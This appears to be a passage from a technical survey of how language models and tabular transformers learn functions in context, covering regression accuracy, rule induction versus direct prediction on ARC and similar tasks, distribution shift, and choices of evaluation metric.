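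In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models regression problems as plain text. Each prompt contained 50 examples and told the model to return only a number. In one set of 100 problems, the output depended linearly on just one of three inputs. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and correct outputs. Gradient boosting and random forests are standard methods that combine many decision trees.

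| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Linear regression had an error above zero because the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimal places. Rounding moves an input by 0.0025 on average, and the average slope was 50, so even the true line's predictions would be off by about 0.125. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024, was therefore close to the best possible score.

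The models also predicted some curves well. On a wavy line, f(x) = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100), eight of the ten most accurate methods were language models. In a separate comparison, Claude 3 Opus beat all 70 versions of nearest-neighbour averaging on every dataset. The models did worse on functions computed by random neural networks. In all these tests, the queries came from the same distribution as the examples, so the scores measure output matching.

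Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, went further and calculated the parameter implied by a language model's answers. A straight boundary divided pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes with meaningless labels, and the boundary's angle was the only parameter. They gave Llama3-8B up to 200 examples of each class, had it classify all 10,000 possible pairs, and fitted a straight boundary to its answers.

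The implied angle was too large when the true angle was 30° and too small when it was 60°. The researchers attribute this pull towards 45° to a bias from the model's original training, since a boundary at 45° separates pairs by which number is larger. Fine-tuning the same model on the same examples gave similar accuracy but a weaker pull.

The order of the examples could also mislead the model. When the two labels strictly alternated, Llama3-8B gave every new pair the label that came next in the sequence, regardless of the pair's numbers. Alternation was the wrong rule, although it fitted the prompt as well as the boundary did.

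### Tests under shift

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses a definition of learning close to distribution-independent accuracy, in which the error must stay low whatever input distributions the examples and queries come from. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each. The nine artificial tasks included deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros, and whether a list of moves leads through a maze. Prompts contained up to 100 examples. The test inputs came from five distributions, one matching the examples and four increasingly far from them.

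Accuracy fell as the test distribution moved away from the examples. The average slope was −0.4 for prompts that contained only examples and −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out intermediate steps. Judging by the reported spreads, these slopes appear to be in percentage points per level of shift. If so, accuracy over the whole range fell by an average of about 2 points with examples alone and 6 points with chain of thought, and by about 11 points for GPT-4o with chain of thought.

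These declines are much milder than the failures of small transformers on steep lines, but the scores are not comparable. Eight of the nine tasks have only two possible answers, so a wrong answer cannot get worse with distance as a numerical error can. Average accuracy also often started near 50%, so it had little room to fall.

Performance varied widely between tasks. With the best prompts, the four models averaged 94% on finding a fixed pattern in a string. The maximum was 95%, because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data. The models averaged 63% on checking routes through a maze and 16% on the one task with a numerical answer, calculating the balance of a vending machine after a series of operations.

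Not knowing the rule cannot explain all of these errors, because average accuracy was only 48% to 58%, depending on the model, even when the prompt included a formal specification of the task. Accuracy was about the same when the prompt described the task in words. These averages include prompts with few or no examples and count badly formatted answers as wrong. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning, but not a robust one. The experiments left out reasoning models, which generate a chain of thought by default. De Wynter expects them to do better but still to be sensitive to shifts.

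### Stating a rule and applying it

Mittal and colleagues found that small transformers can infer the right parameters and then fail to use them properly. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, had already found a similar gap in GPT-4. They used four collections of tasks:

- ACRE, where the model must work out which objects activate a machine.
- MiniSCAN, where it translates made-up commands into sequences of colours.
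- List Functions, where it transforms lists of numbers.
- MiniARC, where it transforms small coloured grids.

Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few examples and asked it to propose five candidate rules. An outside program applied each rule to the examples and reported the best rule's errors to GPT-4, for up to three rounds. The program then applied the final rule to new inputs. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict each new output directly. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were correct and the percentage of tasks in which every output was correct.

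| Dataset | Direct, outputs | Direct, whole tasks | Rule, outputs | Rule, whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 | 28.0 | 82.5 | 59.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 85.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 | 13.8 | 18.7 | 14.6 |

On MiniSCAN, direct prediction got most outputs right but no task completely right. A stated rule treats every query the same way, so it tends to be right or wrong for the whole task. This is clearest when GPT-4 proposed only one rule and received no feedback. On List Functions, these rules gave fewer correct outputs than direct prediction (52% against 65%) but slightly more completely correct tasks (42% against 40%). Direct prediction also lost more accuracy than the rules did on lists longer than those in the examples.

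Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to apply its own rules, without the outside program. On MiniSCAN, the share of tasks it got completely right dropped from over 80% to almost zero. GPT-4 had found the rules but could not apply them, at least when doing so took many recursive steps.

A model can also predict well while stating a wrong formula. When Vacareanu and colleagues let Claude 3 Opus explain its answers, it wrote out a linear formula for one problem, inserted the query and gave the result as 436.60. That is close to the correct answer of 434.54, but the formula gives more than 3,600.

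On the wavy line, Claude 3 Opus stated the rule 0.9102x + 12.1615 and correctly applied it to a query of 31.34 to get 40.69, but the right answer was 30.86. When the researchers asked for the number alone, it answered 30.91, so its direct prediction did not come from the line it stated. This is one of only four explanations that Vacareanu and colleagues describe in detail, so it does not show how often such mismatches occur.

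Two papers compare how well newer models state rules with how well they perform. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests models on text games with hidden rules. Across 48 combinations of model and task, better statements of the rules tended to accompany more efficient success. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings, compared with 0.85 for human players. The paper notes that a model may also succeed by retrieving examples it has seen, without inducing the rule. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. The models with more accurate rules also gave more correct answers on two benchmarks.

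Both results compare overall scores, so they don't measure how often a model's stated rule gives the same answer as the model's direct prediction. Nobody seems to have published such a problem-by-problem comparison on numerical functions for the leading models of 2026.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) notes that rules stated in ordinary language are hard to grade because checking them takes human judgement. A rule written as a program can be checked by running it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) used such programs in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* to compare stating a function with predicting its output on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each ARC puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids related by a rule, which the solver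 must apply to a new grid.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same synthetic puzzles. The induction model wrote Python programs, up to 20,000 per puzzle. The researchers kept the programs that reproduced every example and took a majority vote on the new grid. The transduction model predicted the new grid directly. On 400 puzzles, with two tries each, the results were:

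| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Induction | 38% |
| Transduction | 43% |
| Both, with transduction only when no program fits | 56.75% |
| Average human | 60.2% |

The figure for transduction includes test-time training, which goes beyond in-context learning because it changes the model's weights during testing. It also includes a step that compares predictions across altered versions of each puzzle. Without these two additions, transduction solved 29%.

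Induction was better at precise computations such as counting and at puzzles that combine several concepts, while transduction was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. In a first set of smaller experiments, most puzzles solved by one method were not solved by the other. Retraining from different random starting weights left this division largely unchanged, so chance does not explain it.

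Li and colleagues point out that the two methods should converge with unlimited training data. For straight lines, the weighted sum of two outputs and the explicit formula ax + b already give the same answer. With limited training, however, stating the function and predicting its output are different skills. The competition report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes the same pattern. The best entries using either method alone scored about 40%, and all the top entries combined the two.

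Running a program on the examples gives a check that direct prediction lacks, but about 9% of the programs that reproduced every example still gave the wrong output for the new grid. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) calls such programs "alternative rules" and considers them arguably as valid as the intended ones, because more than one rule can fit the examples.

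### Fitting by code

A language model with access to a computer can write code to find the parameters instead of working them out itself. For a straight line, a short program can store the examples, run least squares and evaluate the fitted line at the query.

This is another way to recover the parameters. They are in the program's memory, where anyone can read them, and changing the stored slope changes the prediction. The language model's hidden states need not contain the slope or the intercept. The model and the computer together can therefore be right for every line and every query, apart from rounding, even if the model's direct predictions are sometimes wrong.

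The model still has to copy the data correctly and choose the function class. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) uses this division of labour to search for scientific equations. A language model such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes an equation with placeholders for its constants, and a standard numerical optimiser fits them to the data.

Fitting the parameters perfectly does not make up for choosing the wrong class of function. For the 50 points from the wavy line, the least-squares line was about 0.97x + 2.94. At x = 31.34 it predicts 33.3, while the right answer is 30.86. That is closer than the line Claude 3 Opus stated, but much less accurate than the model's direct prediction of 30.91.

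Too few examples can leave the class of function undecided. For example, 2ˣ and 1 + x/2 + x²/2 agree at 0, 1 and 2, but at x = 10 they give 1,024 and 56. One more example, at x = 3, would rule out at least one of them. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model's probabilities for candidate programs to choose which example to ask for next. On CodeARC, a benchmark for recovering hidden programs, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model choosing its own queries, and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. Its accuracy was limited by how well those probabilities matched the programs that occurred.

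Noise limits the accuracy of the fit even when the function class is right. For example, if a straight line is sampled at ten inputs spaced evenly from 0 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the outputs, least squares typically misses the true line by about 0.03 at x = 0.5. The fitted slope is typically off by about 0.1, so the error at x = 100 is about 10.

Noise can also make a model reject the correct rule. If one of eight examples is wrong, the true function fits only seven, while a rule with a special exception can fit all eight. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often revised its rules by adding such exceptions. It once changed "remove the value 2" into a rule that removes 6 if the list contains it and 2 otherwise. When they corrupted one example in eight on List Functions, GPT-4's accuracy fell substantially, and warning the model about possible noise only partly restored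 its accuracy.

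## How the choice of test decides which sense is measured

The same predictor can pass one test and fail another. The clearest example is the earlier program that computes a and b by least squares and cuts off its predictions at −2 and 2, the most extreme outputs possible when a, b and x all lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose the program's context contains examples of f(x) = 10x. The program finds a = 10 and b = 0, and answers correctly for any query between −0.2 and 0.2. For queries outside that range, it returns 2 or −2.

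| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, at least two examples | No error |
| f(x) = 10x, queries between −0.2 and 0.2 | No error |
| f(x) = 10x, queries between −1 and 1 | MSE 17.07, normalised MSE 0.51 |
| The same queries, asking only whether the output is positive | Every answer right |
| Slope of the predictions near x = 0 | 10 |
| Slope of the predictions near x = 0.5 | 0 |
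| Values of a and b in the program's memory | Exactly right |

An evaluator would call the program perfect after running only the first test, but would conclude from the third test alone that it had not learned the function, even though its memory contains the right parameters.

### Which shift, and how far

How robust the program looks under shift depends on how large a slope the evaluator tests. For f(x) = ax with a above 2, and queries spread evenly between −1 and 1, the program's MSE is (a − 2)³/(3a) and the mean squared output is a²/3. The normalised MSE is the ratio of the two, (1 − 2/a)³, which is 0.04 for a slope of 3, 0.51 for a slope of 10 and 0.94 for a slope of 100. The program would therefore look robust at a slope of 3 but hardly better than always answering zero at a slope of 100.

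Testing one shift at a time can also miss a failure. The program makes no errors on 2x with inputs up to 1, or on x with inputs up to 2. But on 2x with inputs up to 2, the outputs reach 4 and its normalised MSE is 0.125. Naim, Bolte and Asher therefore also widened the ranges of the inputs and coefficients together.

A test can move the outputs out of range while most inputs stay familiar. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 114 mathematics problems into tables and used a program to compute each row's output. One of the models they tested was TabPFN v2.5, a transformer that takes a table's labelled rows as context and predicts the outputs of new rows.

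The shifted test used the fifth of rows with the largest outputs as queries. On the 100 tables based on grade-school problems, with 102 rows in the context, 96% of these queries had a larger output than any row in the context. Yet in 82% of them, every original input was within the context's range. TabPFN gave the exact answer, after rounding to a whole number, for 39.5% of randomly chosen queries but only 7.8% of the shifted ones.

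### Scores and averages

TabPFN did well in the same shifted test by another score, with a median R² of 0.76. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the outputs, so a perfect predictor scores 1 and one that always returns the average output scores 0.

Cheng and colleagues explain how the two scores can differ so much. A predictor that is always too high by 1 never gives the right whole number, but its R² is 1 − 1/variance, which is 0.9999 if the outputs have a standard deviation of 100.

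They also gave the tables as text to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It answered 39.2% of the shifted queries exactly, but its median R² was −1.25. TabPFN did better on R², but the language model gave more exact answers. Someone reproducing a pricing rule needs exact answers, while a rough estimate may be enough for planning a budget. The language model's average is also not typical of individual tables, since it answered every query correctly in 32 tables and none in 49.

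Raw and normalised errors can rank models differently too. Of the six polynomial models of Naim, Bolte and Asher, the straight-line model had the lowest raw MSE with coefficients between −10 and 10 (27.1, compared with 37.7 for degree 6) but the second-highest normalised MSE (0.65, compared with 0.60 for degree 6). The raw comparison favours straight lines because higher-degree polynomials have larger outputs on average.

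Normalising an error hides its absolute size, which matters to a user with a fixed tolerance. For example, the normalised MSE of the hybrid with built-in ridge regression stayed steady while its raw MSE rose about a hundredfold.

Averages don't show how errors are spread over prompts. If the coefficients lie between −3 and 3, the program with the cut-off answers 64% of queries exactly, so its median error is zero, but its MSE is 0.46 and its largest possible error is 4. Distribution-independent accuracy depends only on the largest error, so a single prompt with a large error rules it out.

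### What the context determines

Some prompts contain too little information for any method to find the function. Naim, Bolte and Asher therefore leave the first two predictions in each straight-line prompt out of the score. Counting those predictions would raise the average MSE of least squares over a 41-point prompt from zero to about 0.015, which is more than 1,600 times the 0.000009 their transformer scored with them left out.

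Short prompts are still useful for telling regression methods apart, as in the comparisons by Akyürek and colleagues, because the methods fit different functions when there are few examples.

The choice of query also affects how to interpret the error. When Garg and colleagues tested a query at right angles to every context input, the best possible normalised error was 1. An error of 1 would be a complete failure on a context that determines the function.

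For more complicated rules, an evaluator can check whether the context was informative by running other methods on it. Cheng and colleagues used PySR, a program that searches for a formula to fit the data. From the same rows, PySR answered every shifted query correctly in 72 of the 100 grade-school tables, while TabPFN did so in 2. In the 14 tables with a linear rule, least squares answered every query correctly, while TabPFN answered about a third correctly. A lack of information cannot explain TabPFN's errors on those tables. For 23 other tables, none of the formula-fitting methods found the answers, so it is unclear whether the rows were sufficient.

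Very simple baselines are also worth running. One baseline ignored the query and always returned the largest output in the context. Some of the shifted queries shared that output, so the baseline was exactly right for 3.9% of them, half of TabPFN's score.

The choice of baseline can also change the explanation of an error. For example, comparing the transformer with cut-off least squares changed the explanation of its errors on steep lines.

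### Implied parameters

An evaluator who wants to know which line a model's predictions follow can compute its implied parameters. The procedure of Akyürek and colleagues has four steps:

1. Choose a context and keep it fixed.
2. Draw fresh inputs to use as queries.
3. Record the model's prediction ŷᵢ for each query xᵢ.
4. Find the parameters w that minimise Σ(ŷᵢ − w·xᵢ)².

The last step applies least squares to the model's predictions instead of the true outputs. Akyürek and colleagues compare two methods by taking the squared distance between the parameters implied by each and averaging it over many contexts.

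Panwar and colleagues used twice as many queries as parameters. If a predictor is exactly linear, one query per parameter is enough to recover its parameters, provided that no query is a linear combination of the others. The extra queries make it possible to check whether the predictions are linear.

Comparing the implied parameters with the true ones can reveal mistakes even when the average error is low. In the earlier example with two highly correlated inputs, the implied parameters would be 2 and 0 instead of the true 1 and 1, although the normalised error was only 0.005.

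Implied parameters can also help distinguish between algorithms. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compares a transformer with least squares and with Newton's method, which approaches the least-squares solution by repeatedly refining an estimate of a matrix inverse. At the twelfth layer, the transformer's implied parameters approached those of least squares once the context had more than one example. Their agreement with least squares dipped when there were about as many examples as parameters, but that with Newton's method did not.

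The method misleads when the predictions do not lie on a line. For the program with the cut-off and examples of 10x, the implied slope depends on the queries:

| Queries spread evenly between | Implied slope |
|---|---|
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 10 |
| −1 and 1 | 2.96 |
| −5 and 5 | 0.60 |

Akyürek and colleagues point out that when a predictor is nonlinear, the procedure gives only the closest linear predictor. Here, for queries between −1 and 1, the fitted line leaves 16% of the predictions' mean square unexplained, a sign that the line doesn't fully describe the predictor.

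When the function has a single input, it is safer to look at the whole curve. Hagiwara gave a trained transformer 50 fixed examples and 100 evenly spaced queries between −3 and 3, and the predictions almost coincided with the least-squares line. The same plot would show the flat parts of the cut-off program's predictions. But even a perfect line would not show that a model stores a slope, since the weighted sum of two outputs also produces a line.

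Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, used a variant of this method on the second version of TabPFN, a model with about 7 million weights trained on some 130 million synthetic tables. They generated linear data with 100 inputs, most of which had no effect, and fitted a linear function to the model's predictions at the context inputs. With 500 examples, ten relevant inputs and little noise, the fitted coefficients had about a thirteenth of the lasso's squared bias and similar variance.

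TabPFN did much worse when all 100 inputs had a coefficient of 1. Its predictions were much less accurate than those of least squares, and more examples did not help. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suspect that such functions were rare in the model's training data, which are not public.

### Tests for the four achievements

The table matches the main kinds of test to the four achievements described earlier. A dash means that the test provides no direct evidence.

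| Test | Right in distribution | Right everywhere | Holds a and b and predicts from them | States a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar prompts | Measures it | Can refute it | – | – |
| Error under shift | – | Can refute it | – | – |
| Label scaling | – | Can refute it | – | – |
| Implied parameters | Can refute it | Can refute it | – | – |
| Probe of the hidden states | – | – | Can find a and b, but not their use | – |
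| Changing the hidden states | – | – | Can show that predictions depend on them | – |
| Asking for the parameters, as Huang and colleagues did | – | – | – | Measures it |

No test in the table can show that a model is right for every line and query, because any set of prompts leaves out almost all of them. Showing this would require a proof about the procedure the model uses.

### When output matching is enough

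Whether a user needs more than output matching depends on where the queries will come from. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 142 real data sets, gives the example of two people with the same table of financial transactions. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions, while Bob wants to stop fraud in new ones.

Alice's queries come from the same pool as her examples, so output matching is enough for her, and she can test a model on randomly chosen rows. Bob has to test on transactions that are later than all his examples, because a random test would overestimate the accuracy he can expect. Testing on later rows would underestimate the accuracy Alice can expect.

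Bob's position is common with real data, and the effect of a shift then depends on more than the model. In *CRUMB*, Heredge, Villani and colleagues (2026) tested three in-context predictors for tables, including TabPFN v2. They ordered the rows of each data set along the direction in which the inputs vary most, and took all context rows from the lower half. They drew the test rows from a window that they moved step by step from the lower half to the upper.

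The table compares two ways of choosing the context by their average accuracy on three classification data sets. One selects rows whose inputs resemble the current batch of queries. The other divides the context rows into clusters in advance and gives each query the nearest cluster.

| Test rows from the upper half | Rows matched to the queries | Nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 74.6% |
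| Half | 78.8% | 66.3% |
| All | 69.9% | 52.8% |

The models' weights and the available rows were the same in both columns. With matched rows, accuracy hardly changed until most of the queries came from the upper half. Some of the final drop may instead occur because the upper half is harder to classify. A comparison with contexts from the upper half would separate the two explanations.

Milder tests give more favourable results. Zhang, Tan and colleagues used measurements of concrete strength and aircraft-wing noise, and shifted the inputs by making some test rows more frequent than others. TabPFN had the lowest error of any method in all four tests. In one, its MSE was 3.1, compared with 11.6 for gradient boosting. However, reweighting produces no new kinds of rows, so these tests measure interpolation.

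The score can also make a shift look mild. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on shifts such as a change of region or income group. The models' ROC-AUC fell by at most 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it ignores errors that leave the ranking unchanged, such as overestimating every probability by the same amount.

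Users often cannot measure the error because they do not yet have the right answers for the new rows. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a warning method for such cases. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to give different predictions from its original ones on the new rows while staying correct on a few labelled rows. These two aims conflict on familiar rows, so the method raises an alarm if the model achieves both unusually easily.

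In tests on 14 data sets, the method raised alarms about harmless shifts less often than its competitors did. The main theorem covers only extreme shifts, so the evidence for moderate shifts is experimental.

A model that matches outputs within the range of its examples can still fail outside it. *From Tables to Time* (2025) uses TabPFN v2 to forecast time series. When a trend carries future values outside the observed range, the predictions stay within or near that range. The paper attributes this to the model's training, in which context and query rows came from the same synthetic table.

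In scientific estimation, the goal is often the parameter itself, such as the effect of a drug dose on blood pressure. When inputs are correlated, a model can predict accurately on familiar inputs without recovering the correct parameter. An output-matching model can still help if another method estimates the parameter.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues used TabPFN to fill in missing outputs in five real data sets, giving it the known outputs of at most 10% of the rows. They then estimated the coefficients with an ordinary linear regression on the completed data. These estimates were closer to the coefficients from the full set of true outputs than estimates from the labelled rows alone were. Because the regression estimated the parameters, TabPFN only had to predict accurately on rows from the same population as its examples.
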